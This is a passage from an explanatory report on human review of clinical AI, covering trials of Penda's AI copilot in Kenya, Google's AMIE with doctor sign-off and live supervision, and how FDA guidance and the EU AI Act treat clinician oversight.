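The left-in-red rate measures adoption, and it says nothing about whether the warnings are right. If every clinician obeyed every bad warning, it would fall to zero. For accuracy, the study compared the final colors with the doctors' grades:

| Final color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
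| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colors were clearly related to error rates for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the color. The doctors found no treatment error in about a third of the visits whose treatment stayed red, so some of those clinicians were probably right to refuse the warning. A third of the visits with a green checkmark for treatment contained an error, which is a problem if clinicians take green as approval.

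This makes the ranking of clinicians a bit worrying, because it counts every unresolved red as a failure, including the justified ones. By the end, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have been practicing excellent medicine, or they may have stopped refusing warnings. Penda could tell the difference by having doctors review a sample of refusals and removing the justified ones from the score.

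There is better evidence that clinicians learned something. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one part came up red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Clinicians were avoiding some problems before the model flagged them, although part of what they learned may have been how to write notes that avoided red ratings.

### Popular, and slower

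Of the 57 clinicians who had the tool, 36 replied to an anonymous survey. All 36 thought it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. They were less enthusiastic about using it, with 42% "very satisfied" and 58% "somewhat satisfied." Clinicians who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply.

One clinician complained of repeatedly getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others wanted fewer prompts, or advice that matched Kenyan guidelines and the drugs they could get. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are seldom wrong.

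The median visit took 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the other group. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so an extra 3.4 minutes per patient would add 17 to 20 minutes of work to each hour. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it dealing with the feedback. Some of it may instead come from the coaching, because visits appear longer when clinicians type during them rather than afterwards.

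### A second trial

Four days after the first study ended, a mostly different team began a randomized trial of nearly the same tool in all 16 clinics. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription.

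Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the tool but is not statistically significant. NPR reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the 23% refers to the adjusted odds, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and only 90 in the AI group. Still, a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

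The trial was too small to find a modest benefit. The team designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was very optimistic for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by an eighth. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The trial's results on the quality of the notes match the first study's. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better in the AI group, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the team found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics or whether clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they do not rule out an improvement.

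The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and what clinicians did about them. It rated 918 as safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. Intensive-care doctors in the sepsis study also followed some parts of the advice they were given and not others.

The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses were partial acceptances, even if every full acceptance and every outright refusal was unjustified. Requiring clinicians to read a warning ensures that they see it, but apparently does much less to ensure that they make a good decision.

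The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why it showed so little benefit for patients and why visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Many of the same clinicians had probably taken part in the first study. If some in the control group had used the tool only weeks earlier and remembered what they learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

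The trial confirms that the tool improves what doctors see in the notes, but it is still unclear whether patients get better faster. The tool ran on GPT-4o both times. Newer models would probably give better advice, but clinicians would not necessarily follow it.

### Who did the evaluating

OpenAI paid for the first study, advised on the tool's development, selected the doctors who graded the notes, and took part in the analysis. Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded grading limit how much these ties could have distorted the results, and the paper openly reports the disappointing figures on patients. The company's interest is easier to see in what the paper emphasizes, such as the estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year. That estimate assumes that the graders' scores reflect real mistakes in care.

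In a safety check of the first version, Penda's own team reviewed 100 of the model's replies and found none that were harmful, while the later panel found potential harm in 7.8%. If the panel's rate applied to Penda's sample, the chance of finding no harmful replies would be about one in 3,000, so the two groups almost certainly used different standards. If only the panel's major concerns count (2.5%), the chance is about 8%, and the two reviews no longer clearly conflict. Penda's team may have been looking only for obvious dangers.

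The second trial was more independent, though not entirely. The Gates Foundation funded it, and researchers who did not know which clinicians had the tool collected the patients' outcomes. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Korom and his colleague Sarah Kiptinness, who both hold stock options in Penda, helped design the trial. Because OpenAI did not choose the six physicians who graded the trial's notes, their agreement with the first panel is good evidence that the improvement in ratings is real. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes, the model's advice and the patients' outcomes, with identifying details removed, within a year of publication. Researchers with no stake in the tool could then grade the warnings and the refusals.

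## Google's supervised AMIE: a doctor signs off on the AI's draft

Penda's clinicians examined their patients and wrote a plan before the software commented on it. Google has tested the reverse order with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model it adapted for research on medical conversations. The AI interviews the patient and drafts the plan, and a doctor later corrects and approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a version designed around this sign-off because regulations generally make a licensed professional responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

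### From interview to approval

The patient and AMIE exchange typed messages. AMIE first asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarizes what it has learned, invites the patient to correct or add to the summary, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.

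During the interview, AMIE must not give individualized medical advice. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, and recommendations include tests, drugs and lifestyle changes. Patients often ask for this advice, and a model trained to be helpful may give it, so a separate guardrail checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it detects advice, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts per turn. When one actor playing a patient asked whether her symptoms could mean cancer, AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would assess her case.

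It is sometimes unclear what counts as advice. Three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The guardrail's classifications matched the labels about 96% of the time, but this comparison used only labels from the two students who agreed with each other most.

After the interview, AMIE drafts a note in the standard SOAP format: what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It writes the two factual parts first and bases the assessment and plan on them. It then drafts a plain-language message to the patient.

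The doctor reviews all this on a screen Google calls the "clinician cockpit". Ten outpatient doctors helped design it, and all of them wanted the SOAP format, which matched their training. They also wanted to read the whole conversation and edit every part of the note. The finished screen shows the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks the patient to come back for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the doctor has decided.

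### Sixty scripted patients

Google tested this design in simulated consultations based on 60 scripts, half of which involved a condition that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle independently. An actor played each patient three times: once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the 20 clinicians in each of the two human groups had to interview the patient by text, give no advice, and write a note and a message for review.

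Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the drafts. A panel of 19 more judged the interviews, the drafts before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. According to *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), neither the reviewers nor the judges knew who had conducted each interview, though AMIE's notes were so much longer that some may have guessed.

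| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21.0% |

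The figures for correct diagnoses come from a Gemini model that compared each note with the script. AMIE runs on Gemini too, so the grading might be biased toward its style, but the human judges also rated AMIE's diagnoses above those of both groups.

The comparison disadvantages the human clinicians more than it appears to. Medical schools teach doctors to connect each question to a possible diagnosis, and doctors in independent practice normally tell patients what they think. In this study they had to interview patients while withholding their conclusions, which nobody had trained them to do. One doctor broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy about plans to order blood tests to adjust her dose, which is ordinary good practice. AMIE had an extra component to prevent such slips.

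The early-career doctors did worse on most measures than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The format probably suited the latter group better, because they had more years of experience on average and nursing courses put more emphasis on taking a full history for its own sake. Typing also favors a language model, which can easily write a long, sympathetic reply or a thorough note. The results show that AMIE can do this particular job well, at least with actors, but Stutz and Harris say that the workflow probably underestimates clinicians considerably and that the results do not show that AMIE is superior to them.

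### Edits that made the draft worse

The study's judges rated AMIE's diagnoses as better after a doctor's edits in only four of the 60 cases, and worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. Editing improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career doctors' drafts and ten of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

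AMIE's drafts started out better, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Some edits may also have been sensible for reasons the judges did not share. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its justification for the diagnoses, and may have had a different clinic or reader in mind than the judges did. Edits tended to worsen AMIE's choice of tests but improved its recommendations for follow-up. Reviewers also often added advice about when to seek more urgent care, which could matter more to a patient than a slightly better list of diagnoses.

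The judges considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7%, they thought the interview had not produced enough information. Yet the paper reports that reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented. Reviewers could check those details against the conversation on the same screen, but they had nothing similar for judging whether the plan was right.

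One of the published cases shows a useful edit and a missed problem in the same message. Amy Zhang, an invented 47-year-old, had burning stomach pain and had vomited what looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. AMIE proposed an urgent examination of her stomach with a camera and a drug to reduce acid. The reviewer added a warning to go to the hospital if the vomiting returned before the examination. But Amy had also told AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches, and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The list of things to avoid in her message included spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen. (The paper mentions a smaller gap, that the reviewer did not specify the name or dose of the acid drug.)

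### Reviewing a patient one has never met

A doctor who gets AI advice during a visit can check it by examining the patient, as clinicians in the sepsis study wanted to do. AMIE's reviewers had only the conversation and the draft, so they could not hear the patient's voice, press on a sore abdomen or ask another question.

This makes the quality of the interview much more important. On average, AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the scripts' designers considered worth asking about, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. No good clinician would ask about all of them, but a reviewer cannot tell how the patient would have answered a question that nobody asked. For instance, AMIE did not ask Amy what her vomit looked like. She mentioned it when AMIE invited her to add anything it had missed. If she hadn't, the reviewer would have read a coherent account of a less urgent illness.

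The reviewer also starts with a finished diagnosis, which may encourage automation bias. But no patient is waiting in the room, so the doctor can take time to reread the conversation or look something up.

In interviews afterwards, reviewers complained that they could only send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. They wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. These options would make it easier to refuse a draft, because a doctor with one small doubt could act on it without requesting a new consultation. K Health, an American company, avoids this problem. Its chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but the clinician who reviews the transcript then deals with the patient directly.

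### Less time, but hard work

Reviewing an AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than conducting a whole consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study with different doctors, and typed consultations are probably slower than spoken ones, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be much smaller. The figure also excludes time spent on any follow-up consultation the reviewer requests. Reviewers spent slightly longer on AMIE's drafts than on human ones, probably because AMIE wrote more.

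Google interviewed seven of the reviewers and asked them to rate the mental effort of each task. They found editing demanding, partly because the same note had to work for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff. AMIE often wrote the patient's account as one long paragraph, but the reviewers would have preferred bullet points. Across AMIE and the human groups, the doctors reported a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed, most often the plan.

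The reviewers still liked working with AMIE, rating the experience as fair or better in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for drafts by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 65% for drafts by early-career doctors. Those interviewed could imagine using it as an "extension of themselves" for follow-up visits and short-term complaints, where getting to know the patient matters less. But they said they would always want to check certain warning signs and examination findings themselves. Because the patients were actors, the reviewers did not have to sign dozens of drafts a day and answer for the mistakes.

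### A hundred real patients in Boston

Google and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, then tried AMIE with real patients under a different kind of supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. This version told patients directly which diagnoses were possible and framed them as topics to discuss with their doctor. One of seven specially trained physicians watched each conversation live through a shared screen, but no doctor approved the diagnoses before AMIE shared them.

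The supervisor had to stop the chat in four situations: an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, serious distress caused by the interaction, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end the session. Supervisors never had to stop one. Brodeur and colleagues say that supervisors made remarks to patients three times: once to check for symptoms of a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not yet happened. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version published in *The Lancet* in October, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

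Two of the three remarks in the earlier account concerned emergencies, and reviewers in the simulated study also often added advice about urgent care. AMIE may be weak at handling emergencies, but the Boston study was not designed to test this, because clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but even among the kind of patients included, the true rate of stops could be up to about 3%. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, so they may have been less likely to challenge AMIE or try to mislead it.

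The patients' own doctors received the conversation and a summary before the visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at either. Research staff had to email the documents, so better software might fix much of this. Under the sign-off design, an unread draft would not have reached the patient, whereas in Boston the patient had already heard AMIE's suggestions and the visit went ahead even if the doctor had not read them.

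Doctors who had read the material found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases and somewhat harmful in one. In interviews, they described shifting from gathering information to verifying it, which left more of the visit for discussing what to do. Some disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice, once when the transcript arrived and again before the appointment. Google's announcement is titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but the study had no comparison group that could show such an improvement.

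The correct diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 55 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and somewhere on the list for 88. These figures probably overstate AMIE's accuracy a little. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, and the doctor who saw the patient may already have read AMIE's list. Judges who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses about equally, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the doctors had examined the patients and could consult their medical records.

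Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, describes a later version that can talk to patients by video. Video might recover some of what text leaves out, but Google has tested this version only in simulations.

Live supervision also requires too many doctors for routine use, because each patient needs one to watch the chat and another for the appointment. The telehealth company Alan uses a less labor-intensive arrangement for its chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or stop the conversation and take over. This still requires a doctor to be available whenever patients are chatting, which delayed sign-off does not. But Google has so far tried its sign-off design only with actors, and the Boston study did not test it, so there is no evidence yet of how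 often doctors would catch AMIE's mistakes about real patients they had never met.

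## Rules in the United States and the European Union: review as a legal condition

Google gave AMIE a sign-off step to fit the rules on who may diagnose and treat patients. Other laws affect clinical AI before it reaches a clinic. In the United States, a program can avoid federal regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check its advice for themselves. The European Union will require that people be able to oversee and override high-risk AI. Both laws concern whether clinicians can review an output, but neither generally requires them to.

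### The four tests of the Cures Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Developers may then need FDA's clearance or approval before they sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. A program has to pass four tests to qualify, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with dozens of examples:

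| Test | What the program must do | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Reading a radiologist's report | Reading the scan |
| Information | Display, analyze or print medical information | Using a single blood glucose result | Using a continuous glucose monitor's readings |
| Recommendation | Support or advise a health professional | Giving a doctor a ranked list of treatments | Advising the patient |
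| Review | Let the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Showing the guideline and how the patient fits it | Showing the advice alone |

The recommendation test also excludes software that replaces or directs the clinician's judgement, so a recommendation that clinicians cannot override would probably fail it. FDA's examples of exempt software include drug-interaction warnings, but none of the examples blocks an order, so it is unclear how the agency would treat a hard stop like the one in Philadelphia.

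Under the review test, the software must be intended to let clinicians rely on their own judgement rather than primarily on its advice. FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also flag anything that could weaken the advice, such as missing data.

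One of FDA's examples shows how demanding this requirement can be. A program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. It still fails the requirement because doctors cannot see which information it used or which variables most influenced the result. They also lack details about the training and test data, such as patients' ethnicity and breast density, so they cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

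Under the review test, FDA leaves a program unregulated because a clinician can check it. But the test depends only on what the software is intended to make possible, so a program can pass even if no clinician ever reads the explanation. Clinicians in the British antibiotic experiment seldom opened the explanations, and in the experiment on acute respiratory failure, explanations did little to reduce the harm from biased advice.

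Some exempt programs are used for major decisions, which makes the exemption harder to defend. FDA's examples include a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient by comparing the results of clinical studies. An oncologist may well be able to check such a list, given the studies and enough time, but the exemption does not require evidence that oncologists would catch a bad ranking.

### FDA's guidance in 2022 and 2026

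FDA has changed how it interprets the four tests, which have stayed the same since 2016. Its guidance is not legally binding, but developers have good reason to follow it because FDA uses it to explain when it expects to regulate their products.

In 2022, FDA interpreted the recommendation test strictly. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, a set of slides by FDA officials Fulmer and Paulsen (2022), lists outputs that failed, including a specific course of treatment, a treatment plan for a particular patient, an urgent alarm and a score for a patient's risk of a specific disease. ONCOCIN would have failed this version of the test because it worked out a particular patient's drugs and doses.

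FDA's reason was automation bias. According to the 2022 text, people are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when it is the only one given than when it is one item in a list (the text is reproduced in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite that title). Critics thought the agency was reading too much into the law. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), developers seemingly had to list several options even when only one made medical sense.

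FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 to remove a leftover phrase. A program that gives a single recommendation still fails the recommendation test. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program passes the other three tests, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Such programs are still legally devices, and FDA could decide to enforce the rules again without a change in the law, so *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, isn't quite right to describe them as exempt.

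The revision also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the recommendation test to the review test. Covington notes that this makes little practical difference because software for urgent decisions remains a regulated device either way.

### One antibiotic program under both versions

One of FDA's examples is a program that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Small changes in its design affect how FDA treats it. In the table, the program advises doctors and explains its advice unless otherwise noted.

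| Version of the program | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks several suitable antibiotics | Exempt | Exempt |
| Names one antibiotic, the only appropriate choice | Regulated device | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Names one antibiotic when others would also be appropriate | Regulated device | Regulated device |
| Ranks several antibiotics without explaining why | Regulated device | Regulated device |
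| Ranks several antibiotics and analyzes spectroscopy data to identify the infection | Regulated device | Regulated device |
| Names one antibiotic for a patient who needs it immediately | Regulated device | Regulated device |

Only the second row changes. The difference between the second and third rows could cause trouble, because FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Doctors can treat many infections with any of several antibiotics, but some developers will probably overestimate how often only one drug is appropriate. A developer that believes its program qualifies will not normally ask FDA first.

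It is hard to say how much the 2022 approach improved safety. The revised guidance drops the argument that people accept single answers too readily, and none of the experiments with planted errors compared a single answer with a list. The closest evidence comes from the sepsis study, where adding a chart of alternative treatments hardly changed how often clinicians agreed with the AI. The study was small, but it gives no reason to think a list greatly improves review.

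The limit on urgent decisions probably matters more. FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice, so it regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, even if the software uses only ordinary information from the patient's record. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper published by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the mammography and Pakistani experiments have since produced much better evidence of automation bias. Neither experiment tested whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

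The FDA has not said exactly when a decision becomes urgent. It treats a program as supporting urgent decisions if it predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours or uses daily measurements to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need to go to the hospital, but not if it gives a general estimate of future heart risk.

In the guidance, FDA names AI and machine learning among the methods that developers may need to describe to clinicians, so Covington goes slightly too far in calling it "silent on AI". But FDA doesn't explain how a chatbot for doctors could pass the review test. A language model can produce a fluent justification for its advice, and a clinician may be unable to tell whether that justification reflects how the model arrived at the advice.

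### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires all "high-risk" AI to be designed for human oversight, with no exemption for AI that gives reviewable advice. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this category covers all AI medical devices except a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves.

Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

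- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The ability to stop a system matters most when the system acts by itself. For example, if someone stops a pump that adjusts a patient's insulin, the patient still needs treatment, so the pump might return to a preset dose.

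Article 14 appears to rule out advice that nobody can refuse, because it gives the people assigned to oversee a system the power to override it. Those people need not be the clinicians at the bedside. If a European hospital adopted the sepsis rule that the nurse Melissa Beebe described in Sacramento, under which nurses needed a physician's approval to ignore an alert, it could name physicians as the overseers and argue that it complied, even though nurses still could not ignore an alert on their own.

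The requirement on automation bias is also fairly weak, because the overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of it. In the Pakistan trial, planted errors misled many physicians even though they had been trained in how to evaluate AI output. Awareness may help a little, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

Article 14 requires people to check each result only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so it does not require anyone to check each medical result. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Some insurance laws are stricter about human review than either Article 14 or the Cures Act because they require a clinician to make the decision to deny care.

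### What hospitals must provide, and when

Hospitals have their own duties under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. Before introducing a high-risk system at work, they must inform affected staff and their representatives.

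"Necessary support" could be the most useful phrase in Article 26, because it might oblige a hospital to give reviewers enough time. But the article sets no minimum time per case and no limit on the number of cases. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority and then send them 200 results an hour. Regulators or courts would have to decide whether this counted as necessary support.

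None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them by adopting a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was August 2, 2027, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and access to essential services, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

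The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. The separate duty to choose trained overseers remains in the current wording, given in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

MedTech Europe, the medical device industry association, wanted more than a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it says it had asked for the high-risk requirements to be implemented through device law alone. Industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not.

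Article 14 could still change for medical devices before 2028. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would go much further and leave the AI Act applying to medical devices only to a limited extent. Hospitals can reasonably prepare for Article 14, but its final form is not settled.

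### The case against relying on the reviewer

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026) that this approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor follows the AI, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

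The doctor therefore does extra work because of the tool's mistake and also bears the legal risk of correcting it.

The Cures Act and Article 14 require only that a clinician be able to review or override an AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues overstate this when they say that FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them. In practice, the difference may not help doctors much, because a patient's lawyer can ask why a doctor who could have caught an error didn't.

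Their criticism that responsibility moves to doctors applies better to exempt software, which FDA does not regulate because the clinician is supposed to check it, than to their thyroid example. The thyroid tool analyzes an ultrasound image, so it fails the input test, and its American developer cannot avoid regulation by pointing to the doctor's review. The criticism also fits the risk scores that hospitals build themselves and the general-purpose chatbots they mention, which often go unregulated.

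Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, is more concerned with whether individual clinicians can do the job at all. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarizes his argument that most have neither the expertise nor the time. One of his examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the original hospital's environment instead of signs of the disease.

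A doctor who sees one X-ray at a time would find this very hard to notice, because each wrong result might look like an ordinary mistake. The pattern would become clear only after somebody compared results across hospitals. The same applies to a model that works less well for one ethnic group. Better explanations on the screen would not necessarily help, because the doctor would still be looking at a single patient.

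In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give reviewing clinicians clear and limited tasks, with training and continued support. In the long term, he wants the FDA and medical organizations to test AI as an independent tool, used with little oversight from clinicians. He also wants experts to audit random samples after it goes on sale. He expects such systems to widen access to care, because poorer clinics could use them without specialists to check the output.

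Random audits are a better way to find systematic faults than asking every doctor to look for them. They would also show how often the software is wrong when nobody corrects it, which is evidence that many current debates lack. But they can easily miss rare errors. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, an audit of 500 recommendations has about a 61% chance of finding none. Poorer clinics may also struggle to audit AI themselves, so Price's plan depends on somebody else doing it for them.

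### The case for a responsible clinician

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients should know what AI is doing in their care, be able to question or refuse it, and be able to reach a person with enough information to understand the decision and the power to alter, suspend or reverse it. On this view, the override protects patients as well as the doctor's professional freedom.

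Yu argues this without presenting data showing that such rights make patients safer, and acknowledges that they might fail in some situations. Explaining the AI to a patient in an emergency could delay treatment, an unconscious patient can't object, and a right to refuse AI is of little use if the clinic can't provide care without it.

The argument is still good, because errors do not always show up in the data that an auditor sees. A patient may know that a recommendation rests on a wrong medical history, or may react badly to a drug that was a reasonable choice. Somebody has to be able to listen and change the plan that day, because finding the error in next month's audit would help only future patients.

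Price mainly objects to making individual clinicians responsible for checking every recommendation, while Yu wants patients to be able to reach a clinician with real power over the decision. A hospital could address both concerns by letting well-tested software handle routine recommendations, auditing a sample of them, and giving patients quick access to a doctor who can overrule the software. The doctor would be responsible for responding to problems, but not for catching every error. Utah's prescription pilot, which operates under a waiver of state rules, is an early test of removing routine review.

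### Four conditions for meaningful review

A hospital that relies on clinicians to review AI should at least make the task possible. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes four conditions that Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for all four from when they buy a system until they retire it.

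These conditions explain several of the earlier failures. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim but did not take the time to read it. Beebe knew enough to doubt the sepsis alert but lacked the authority to ignore it. AMIE's reviewers could reject a draft but had few ways to act on a small doubt.

American and European law cover the conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Cures Act, as FDA reads it | EU AI Act |
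|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers should explain the method, data and test results | Overseers must be able to understand the system and have the necessary training |
| Time | Excludes urgent decisions, but says nothing about workload | Requires "necessary support", without setting a minimum |
| Authority | Software may not direct the clinician's judgement, but an employer's protocol may | Hospitals must choose overseers with authority |
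| Ability to intervene | Not a separate requirement | Overseers must be able to override and stop the system |

The American column has a gap on authority because the Cures Act classifies software and does not govern hospitals' instructions to their staff. California's new law on clinicians' independent judgement partly fills this gap by placing a duty on health facilities, but most of the protection for a nurse who refuses was in the bill the governor vetoed.

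The four conditions are better treated as a minimum standard, because meeting them does not guarantee good review. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had training, time and the freedom to reject the advice, and wrong advice still misled them. A hospital that cannot meet the conditions should not count the reviewing clinician as a safeguard, and even a hospital that meets them needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

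### Would a jury punish the override?

A doctor who has the authority to override AI may still be afraid to do so. Several clinicians in the earlier interviews worried that they would have to justify disagreeing with it in court. Researchers have tested this fear by asking members of the public to judge imaginary malpractice cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a description of a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

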